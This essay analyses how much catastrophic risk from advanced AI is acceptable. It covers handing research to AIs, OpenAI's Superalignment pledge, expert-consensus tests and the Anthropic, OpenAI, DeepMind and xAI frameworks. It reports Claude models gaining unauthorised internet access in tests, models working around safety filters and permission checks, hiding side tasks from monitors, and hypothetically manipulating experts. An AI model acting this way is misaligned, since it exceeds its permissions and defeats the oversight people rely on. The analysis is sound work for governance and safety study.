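To bring the estimate below 5%, the developer would need to be about 96% sure. So a threshold on a cliff requires confidence in an argument, much as it did for the particle colliders. Yudkowsky asks for the same thing in words when he says he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI won't kill everyone. Adding a number helps only if people can tell whether 96% confidence is justified or wishful thinking.

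### Handing the work over to AI

Plans that lower risk step by step usually reach a point at which AIs take over the research. In *Types of handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AIs in a position to take over the world if the AIs chose to. They hand over decisions when AIs in effect decide what happens, even if a person still formally approves it. A company that let its AIs design their own successors and run its network security would already have handed over trust, even if humans still made every formal decision.

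Kokotajlo says that, to a first approximation, people should trust only trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt disagreed. He thinks handing over could well be right even if there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, provided the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo urged people not to treat this as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. But he accepted that the alternatives could be worse, and thought he and Greenblatt disagreed little in substance.

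Greenblatt's position replaces a fixed limit with a comparison. Suppose handing over now carries a 25% risk. Waiting six months would cut this to 15%, but there is a 20% chance that a careless rival gets there first, with a 70% risk. The risk of waiting is then

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 70% = 26%.

Handing over now looks very slightly better. A 10% limit would forbid both options without showing which is better. But the company itself estimates its rival's carelessness and has an interest in making that estimate high. If the rival's risk were 60% instead of 70%, waiting would be better.

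Critics in the discussion questioned whether handing over to AIs is a yes-or-no event. One compared it to a company whose staff could destroy the business if they all decided to, although nobody would say the shareholders had handed over trust on a particular day. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny likewise describe a spectrum, in which a company might rely on AIs for some tasks, keep close control of others, and let people handle strategy for longer. AIs can take on more work gradually, but at some point people lose the ability to take control back and can no longer correct mistakes. Letting the process continue past that point is a decision to hand over, even if nobody records it as one.

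Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen prefer to hand safety work over to AIs deliberately. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of their 2026 draft plan, covers a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would stop making its AIs more capable once they were just able to take over safety work. It would spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, then hand over the work with some time left. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse and drift into dependence as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

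Even for this careful version, the roadmap says that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". It recommends the plan only because the company has so little time and the danger from others may be higher still. If such a takeover killed more than a billion people, the plan could fail to meet even Yudkowsky's bar. The roadmap also considers letting competitors overtake the company, so that it can put all its resources into safety research and pass on the results. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, but that in hindsight letting competitors overtake may look like the obviously moral choice.

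*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's view that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, which the current course does not give them. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively guess that after a good handover, AIs with a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. They would like safety cases to control each further increase in ability but think this unlikely. They expect that the people in charge will have to guess how much of their lead to use before handing over and how much to leave for the AIs.

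## OpenAI's 2023 pledge to "solve" alignment, and expert agreement as the test

OpenAI set out to hand alignment research to AIs three years before Greenblatt and Larsen drafted their plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement to the problem.

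The team would first build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast computing power to scale up its work on aligning superintelligence. Before trusting this AI researcher, it would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

In a footnote, OpenAI said that to call the problem solved, it would also need "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". If it did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions, OpenAI hoped its findings would help the company and the community plan.

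The pledge therefore describes a milestone that OpenAI would either reach or miss by mid-2027, and other researchers would help judge which. OpenAI did not specify what probability of catastrophe could remain at that point. "Very high" confidence might mean 95% or 99.99%, and the chance of being wrong is 500 times larger at 95%.

### How Leike expected to know

In 2023 Leike told Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the basic task was to distinguish an AI that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching. He wanted to separate the methods for training a model from those for checking it, because a model trained on the checks could learn to pass them without being aligned.

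Leike described one possible measurement in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan from the same month as the announcement. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a good answer. They train one version of a model to tell the two answers apart, and ask another version to criticise the flawed one. If the first version spots the flawed answer 95% of the time but the second mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, the model can apparently detect many problems that it doesn't report.

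Filan worried that people might reward criticisms that merely sound right, and so end up with a model that is good at persuading them. Leike agreed that this was an important concern and proposed training a model to deceive people for a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and measuring how much help it needed to get past the checks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, objected that the dangerous failures are the ones that nobody trained for and that take unexpected forms. A test with deliberately deceptive models shows only that the checks can catch the kinds of deception researchers thought to create.

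Leike also gave Filan some intermediate goals, which were for the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the AI researcher and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. When Yudkowsky asked online how Leike would tell if the team was failing, Leike said he would watch the data as it came in, including how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Zvi called it "fatal" to judge progress on superintelligence by the alignment of current models, because methods that work on current models may not work on superintelligence.

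Leike did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and told Filan he didn't think anyone else did either. In his plan, as in other step-by-step plans, people would have to align only the first automated researcher, a system about as capable as themselves, and each system would then align its successor. But the four-year goal covered all the successors too, up to systems vastly smarter than humans. He wanted much more confidence in those systems than test results could provide, and hoped some formal proof might be possible.

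He said OpenAI had to convince "the scientific community or the safety community" rather than judge for itself, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. He also wanted independent auditors, and acknowledged that his own team could not fill that role.

### What Leike and OpenAI have said since

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that it never received the promised computing power. Leike had told Wiblin that the 20% was for the problem as a whole and that other teams might spend much of it, so the promise was looser than many people assumed. The team closed without claiming a solution, so nobody applied the footnote's test.

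Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says he is more optimistic than ever, but that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. His optimism rests partly on audits in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better on these audits than Anthropic's models from six months earlier. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure so far. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce.

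He still thinks the job is to build a trustworthy AI researcher, which he now considers "in sight". His standard is a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment work and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The essay doesn't repeat the requirement to convince outsiders. A commenter on the essay argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

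Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he doesn't regard the problem as solved.

OpenAI's current chief scientist describes alignment as a matter of degree. In *An Alien Mind*, published ten months before the deadline OpenAI set in 2023, Pachocki (2026) writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". By this standard, how much alignment is enough depends on how fast developers are scaling. He adds that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is becoming less reliable. He wants the companies' voluntary frameworks, including OpenAI's own system of capability levels,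 to become compulsory "safety bars" that auditors or governments could enforce, but he doesn't say how much risk the bars should allow.

### A prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark, proposed expert agreement as a condition for allowing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". This wording makes both conditions necessary but leaves open whether meeting them would be enough to lift the prohibition.

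In a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, several signatories differ on what safety requires. Stuart Russell describes the Statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Bengio asks for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is far stricter. The actor Stephen Fry says people could by definition neither understand nor control superintelligence. If he is right, scientists could never correctly agree that it was controllable.

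Public support is easier to measure. In the institute's American poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The reported result doesn't establish Tegmark's conclusion that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since people can reject unregulated development without opposing a race, and some respondents may have had no opinion. The Statement also doesn't specify how much support would count as "strong".

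In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but waiting "until proven safe" worried him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had signed the Statement and assumed the condition was there to make it more acceptable to people like Ball.

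Ball's worry has some merit if researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building one. OpenAI's 2023 plan suggests a partial answer, since an AI that does research at a human level could produce evidence about safety without breaking a ban on superintelligence. But scientists would still have to judge the first superintelligence on evidence from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect such evidence to fail in that case.

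Tegmark defended the Statement's lack of detail by pointing out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable defence of a campaign, but it doesn't help an official who later has to decide whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. Zvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which he describes as "very low" but not zero.

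### Who has to agree, and about what

OpenAI's footnote names the machine learning *and* safety community, while Leike told Filan that the company had to convince the scientific *or* the safety community. The difference could decide whether OpenAI passes the test. Suppose there are 10,000 machine learning researchers and 500 safety researchers, and that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second are convinced. About 88% of all the researchers are then convinced, which looks like broad agreement. But if each group has to agree separately, OpenAI fails the test, because most of the safety researchers, who specialise in the danger, are unconvinced. The Statement asks for "scientific" consensus without saying which scientists count, and the number of signatures can't settle that.

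Even a very high level of agreement can leave a high estimate of risk. Suppose 95% of experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other 5% put it at 50%. Giving every expert equal weight, the average is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%.

The minority accounts for nearly all of this. Someone might reasonably give the dissenters less weight if their arguments were poor, but counting the experts on each side doesn't show whether they were. Experts who rely on the same few studies could also all be wrong.

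Expert agreement is also a less reliable test when AIs help produce the evidence. Leike warned Filan that a capable AI doing research might present its results in a way that wins support for techniques that would give it more power. If it succeeded, the experts would agree and the test would be met even though the system was misaligned. OpenAI's wording allows for this to some extent, because it says that solving the problem "includes" convincing the community, which implies that more is required. But nobody has a set of known correct answers against which to check the community's judgment.

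A numerical threshold would still require expert judgement. If a law capped the risk at 0.1%, somebody would have to decide whether a developer's estimate was credible, and outside experts would be better placed to do that than the developer. Expert agreement is a reasonable way to assess such evidence, but the experts also need to know what they are being asked. A government that required nine out of ten members of a panel to agree that the risk was below some level would have to choose that level, which neither OpenAI nor the Statement has done.

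### What happens if experts never agree

Experts still disagreed widely in early 2026. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Russell also thought aligned AI was possible, but said companies needed to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. A researcher could accept both Dalrymple's estimate and Russell's standard, and conclude that alignment had gone better than expected but was still far from good enough.

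Leike anticipated this difficulty. He told Filan that he worried less about systems everyone agreed were unsafe, because he expected nobody would deploy them. He was more scared of a system that was probably fine but still worried a few experts, while the company lost perhaps a billion dollars for every week it waited. The experts might ask for one more week, find nothing conclusive, and ask for another. Filan added that delay could also reduce safety if the system would have helped with alignment research. Leike's answer was to get much better at measuring alignment, so that experts had less to disagree about. That would help, but a company would still have no rule for what to do if its experts were divided when money ran short.

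The OpenAI pledge and the Statement would have opposite effects if experts kept disagreeing. The Statement's prohibition would stay in place, so a persistent minority could delay the benefits of superintelligence indefinitely. OpenAI never said it would stop building more capable systems if it failed to convince the community. Leike said only that the company would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and that what came next would depend on the state of the world. Zvi complained at the time that the announcement had no real plan for failure. With experts as divided as they were in early 2026, what happens without a consensus would matter more than exactly what "consensus" means.

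### One outcome under several definitions

Experts could also disagree about whether alignment was solved because they meant different things by "solved". Carlsmith separates three ways to prevent a loss of control. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, though they may still get the main benefits of superintelligence another way, such as from narrower AIs. They *handle* the problem if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited purposes, such as mathematical research. They *solve* it only if they can also safely use the agents' main abilities.

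He then describes five stricter standards and sets them aside. To see how the standards differ, suppose a company builds superintelligent agents that follow instructions, accept correction and can help with almost anything. Its precautions make it 20% slower than a careless rival. The agents say they don't know how to make much more capable successors safe. They also don't fully share the values their developers would hold after long reflection. Five years later, the rival's AI escapes and takes control of the world.

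| Standard | What it requires | Met when the company succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving, in Carlsmith's sense | Safe use of the agents' main abilities, access to the main benefits, and no loss of control so far | Yes |
| Safety at all scales | Being able to move safely to the most capable AI possible | No, the agents don't know how |
| Fully competitive safety | Doing so while keeping up with even the most careless rivals | No, the precautions cost too much time |
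| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first few decades | No, it comes after five years |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control ever | No |
| Complete alignment | AIs that fully share the values people would endorse on reflection | No |

If the takeover came after a hundred years instead of five, the company would have achieved near-term but not permanent safety. Carlsmith's verdict also changes with time, because he counts any loss of control as failure. He acknowledges that it sounds strange to say someone solved a problem and then failed at it later.

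He chooses the weaker definition mainly because meeting it would give people safe, superintelligent help with whatever remains. The agents could work on aligning their successors, or advise people to stop. He also thinks that precautions need only be practical under the competition that actually exists, and that AIs need not share all human values if people can still limit and correct them. These are good reasons for a researcher to aim at his version first. For a government deciding whether to permit superintelligence, near-term safety is probably closer to what the public would understand by "solved", since a cure for cancer would matter little to people if the rival's AI took over five years later.

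The choice of definition can greatly change a risk estimate without any change in what people believe about AI. Suppose that, before building anything, the company sees a 90% chance of solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense. If it succeeds, it sees a 70% chance that nobody loses control over the next thirty years. Its chance of achieving both is

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

The company would therefore estimate a 10% chance of falling short on Carlsmith's definition, and a 37% chance if it also had to keep the world safe for thirty years. None of the six standards determines whether either figure is low enough to go ahead. Carlsmith says he will not try to assess in detail how much danger people should accept for the benefits.

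## Anthropic: "low" risk in its reports, double-digit odds from its staff

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised not to build a dangerous system unless it could keep the risk acceptable. It later withdrew that promise and now publishes reports that rate its models' risk in words. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its chief executive and one of its leading safety researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

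### The pledge to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The policy defined acceptable risk by the safeguards required instead of by a probability. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of protections, which it called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

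Others did propose numbers. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggested tying each level to a yearly risk, so that a company that set level 4 at 1 in 10,000 would set level 3 at 1 in a million. These figures were for the risk before safeguards, so they would have determined when a model needed more protection, but not how much risk could remain once that protection was in place.

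Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

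In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but they had moved slowly. Some of the protections it might need at higher levels were more than any single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

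Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old policy by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly making it meaningless. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested.

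Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how much the pausing company restrains the others. Suppose four developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.97^4 ≈ 11.5%.

If one of them stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 8.7%. The pause would make things worse only if the risk from each of the other three rose by a third, to about 4%. That could happen if they relied on the first company's safety research or felt pressure to match its standards, but Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate this effect. All four developers can use the same argument against pausing. If they all accept it, nobody pauses and the risk stays at 11.5%, even though stopping together would have removed it.

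### When the current policy requires a delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still promises delays in some cases. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed to match them.

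These promises don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to address. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The promises also apply only to very advanced systems. Anthropic will call a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because AIs are doing the research. In July the company clarified that AI tools would not count if they only kept progress from slowing. Anthropic judges that its models are still well below the level of its human researchers, so by its own account the promises do not yet apply.

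In all other cases the policy requires an explanation. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must say whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the company judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

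Anthropic's policy names no risk grade at which the company must stop, so even a finding that the risk is high would not oblige it to. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similarly loose decision rule while risk estimates are poor, but they would have the company compare its estimate with a stated limit.

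### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began grading the risk from misaligned models before the new policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models in use that summer. Karnofsky, who had argued that humanity might survive largely through luck, co-wrote the report. Anthropic published later grades in risk reports and in system cards, which it releases with its models.

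| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Grade for misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
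| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's grades concern a narrower event than human extinction. They cover the risk that a model, acting without instructions to do so, tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in its successor's training data.

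Anthropic assessed Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already graded "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the grade for Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Anthropic gave a fuller argument in its August Risk Report. It distinguished faults it already knows about, unknown faults that affect everything a model does, and unknown faults that appear only in certain situations. The risk from each is the probability that the fault exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm. Known faults certainly exist, but Anthropic thinks they would do little harm and that it would probably catch them. It is less confident that it could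 contain an unknown fault affecting everything a model does, so it relies mainly on such a fault being very unlikely.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at doing things in secret. Nobody has seen a model commit serious sabotage, which is good evidence that none has if that claim is true, but much weaker evidence if models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks.

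That record became harder to rely on during the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic says the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

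These incidents show that keeping transcripts is of little use until somebody checks them. They aren't direct evidence that Anthropic's monitoring of its own systems fails, because they happened in tests with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, attributes the new grade to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company still thought its arguments would probably support "very low". The main change between the July and September cards was therefore that Anthropic trusted its own reasoning less. This is consistent with Ord and colleagues' view that a greater chance of a flaw in a safety argument raises the risk, even if the argument itself hasn't changed.

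In automated tests, the new model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined, which could still mean thousands of cases in 100 million outputs. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task each time, and reports finding no long-term deception or deliberate underperformance. But the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is also a reason to trust the monitoring results less.

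After the incidents, the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, but is not slowing development broadly. Keeping Model 2 private prevents customers from misusing it, but does less to prevent sabotage, because a model working inside Anthropic has the best opportunities to interfere with safety research or with later models.

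### What the words leave open

Anthropic's policy page (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but their overall grades come without probabilities. This matters especially when an argument multiplies several factors. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a dangerous fault and a failure of the safeguards, and the company calls both "low". The combined probability is 1% if "low" means 10%, but 0.01% if it means 1%, a hundred times smaller. Two readers could agree with every step of the argument and still disagree about whether the result was close to a British nuclear limit.

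A verbal grade can also hide a trend. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low" but higher than before, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Zvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk was rising because alignment methods were improving more slowly than the models' abilities, and that some people would take the absence of a disaster as a sign that it was falling. Anthropic disclosed the increase each time, but because "very low" has no upper limit, nobody outside the company could tell how much further the risk could rise before the grade changed.

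The reports are still useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi says he was wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. Outsiders can use that information to question the company's reasoning, even though they can't check its risk grade against a limit.

### How a "low" grade fits with odds above 10%

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as adding that the company was doing what it could but so far had no "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

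Both figures are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has himself given 10–20%, told CNN that anyone offering such a probability was making a wild guess. Amodei's range, as Axios reports it, also has no time limit and no definition of how bad the outcome has to be, so it isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's estimate.

Hubinger's estimate is compatible with the "low" grade. He was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report, and he worries mainly about future systems. The grades cover models that existed on a particular date, mostly at one company, while his estimate covers models from every developer over the next ten years, probably including superintelligence.

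Suppose someone expects five more generations of AI and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% for the first, then 0.05%, 0.3%, 2% and 8%, assuming in each case that the earlier ones went well. The programme risk is

1 − (0.9999 × 0.9995 × 0.997 × 0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 10.2%.

This person can honestly call the current model's risk very low and also expect a one in ten chance of disaster, because nearly all the danger comes from the last two generations, which nobody has built or tested.

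Even a company that promised to grade each new model's risk and stop when the grade became too high could face a large programme risk, and Anthropic's policy doesn't promise this. One reason is that small risks add up. Someone could plausibly call a risk of 0.26% low in each of forty quarterly Risk Reports, but over those ten years the total risk would be about 10%.

Another is that a dangerous model may pass. Suppose 5% of future models have a dangerous hidden goal, and the assessment correctly clears every safe model but also clears 20% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

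(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

If models become better at hiding and the assessment clears 80% of the dangerous ones, the risk from each approved model quadruples to about 4%. The test results would look as good as before, or better, because more models would pass. A company that gave the same grade for the same results would therefore report no change. This is why it matters that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at completing hidden tasks.

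Finally, a company's assessments cover only its own models. Anthropic could stop at the right moment and a competitor could still cause the catastrophe that Hubinger fears. His 10% is therefore not a forecast of what Anthropic will do, and no improvement in the company's reports could reduce the risk from competitors.

### Whether continuing to build reveals an accepted level

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned the day before Hubinger's post. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

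If Anthropic's leaders expect a catastrophe with a probability of 10–25% and carry on building, they don't necessarily accept a risk of that size, because Amodei's estimate is of a danger that Anthropic can only partly control. The company in the earlier example does accept a 2% risk when it releases its model, because the release causes the risk and the company could avoid it by not releasing.

Suppose Amodei thinks the total risk is 20% if Anthropic continues and 19% if it stops. By continuing, he accepts one extra percentage point of risk in return for the benefits. If he instead thinks the risk would rise to 22% without Anthropic, he would continue even if he were unwilling to accept any additional risk. The total risk if Anthropic continues is 20% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how much additional risk he would accept.

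The defence depends on which alternatives the company considers. Anthropic could also keep its existing models, use them for safety research and build nothing more capable, or it could work much harder to secure an international halt. If one of these options would bring the total risk down to 10%, choosing 20% would mean accepting ten extra percentage points of risk. A company that earns its money from new models has an incentive not to look too hard for such alternatives.

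Anthropic could also say that it is accepting only the risk from its next model and will stop before the dangerous ones. That would be a good answer if it had said where it would stop. Its policy no longer contains an unconditional stopping point, and the conditional ones don't apply if a competitor is close behind. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from later models should care more about this than about whether the current risk is graded "low" or "very low".

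Hubinger gave a personal view and doesn't make the final decision about releases. Amodei does, together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, so his estimate is better evidence of how much risk the company is prepared to tolerate. It shows at least that Anthropic doesn't follow a rule of leaving the industry when the overall risk reaches 10%, though not that Amodei considers such odds acceptable. The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it. Hubinger's figure amounts to roughly a 1% risk of death a year for everyone alive, about a hundred times the British limit for members of the public near an industrial plant.

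### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

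The Business Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea. Their agreement weakens the argument that rivals would carry on if Anthropic slowed down. But praising an essay is easy, and Altman's pledge to match Anthropic covered only the evaluators. A company that wanted to slow down would still need a way to confirm that the others had too.

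Evaluators inside each company could help with this. Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models if necessary when it has strong evidence that its competitors can show their own models to be safe. At present it would have great difficulty getting that evidence, so the promise may never apply. The evaluators could provide the evidence. They could also check the argument behind a grade of "low", including how often the monitoring misses something. But to judge whether a model was safe enough to continue, they would need a limit to compare it with, and neither Anthropic's policy nor the three steps in Amodei's essay sets one.

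## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI: capability levels, test scores and safety cases

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not publish a limit on the probability of catastrophe. All three require the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable, and let their own people judge whether it is. xAI used to require its models to stay below stated scores on two tests, but its latest framework has no such limits.

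OpenAI currently sets out its own rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's rules are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and xAI's are in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Date | Condition for accepting the remaining risk |
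|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | 15 April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Governance | 28 May 2026 | Residual risk is "within acceptable levels", allowing for safety margins |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Safeguards have brought residual risk to "an acceptable level" |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | xAI has determined the risks "to be acceptable" |

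### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical level if it opens up an unprecedented route to such harm, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen or by breaking into many well-protected computer systems without human help. In self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

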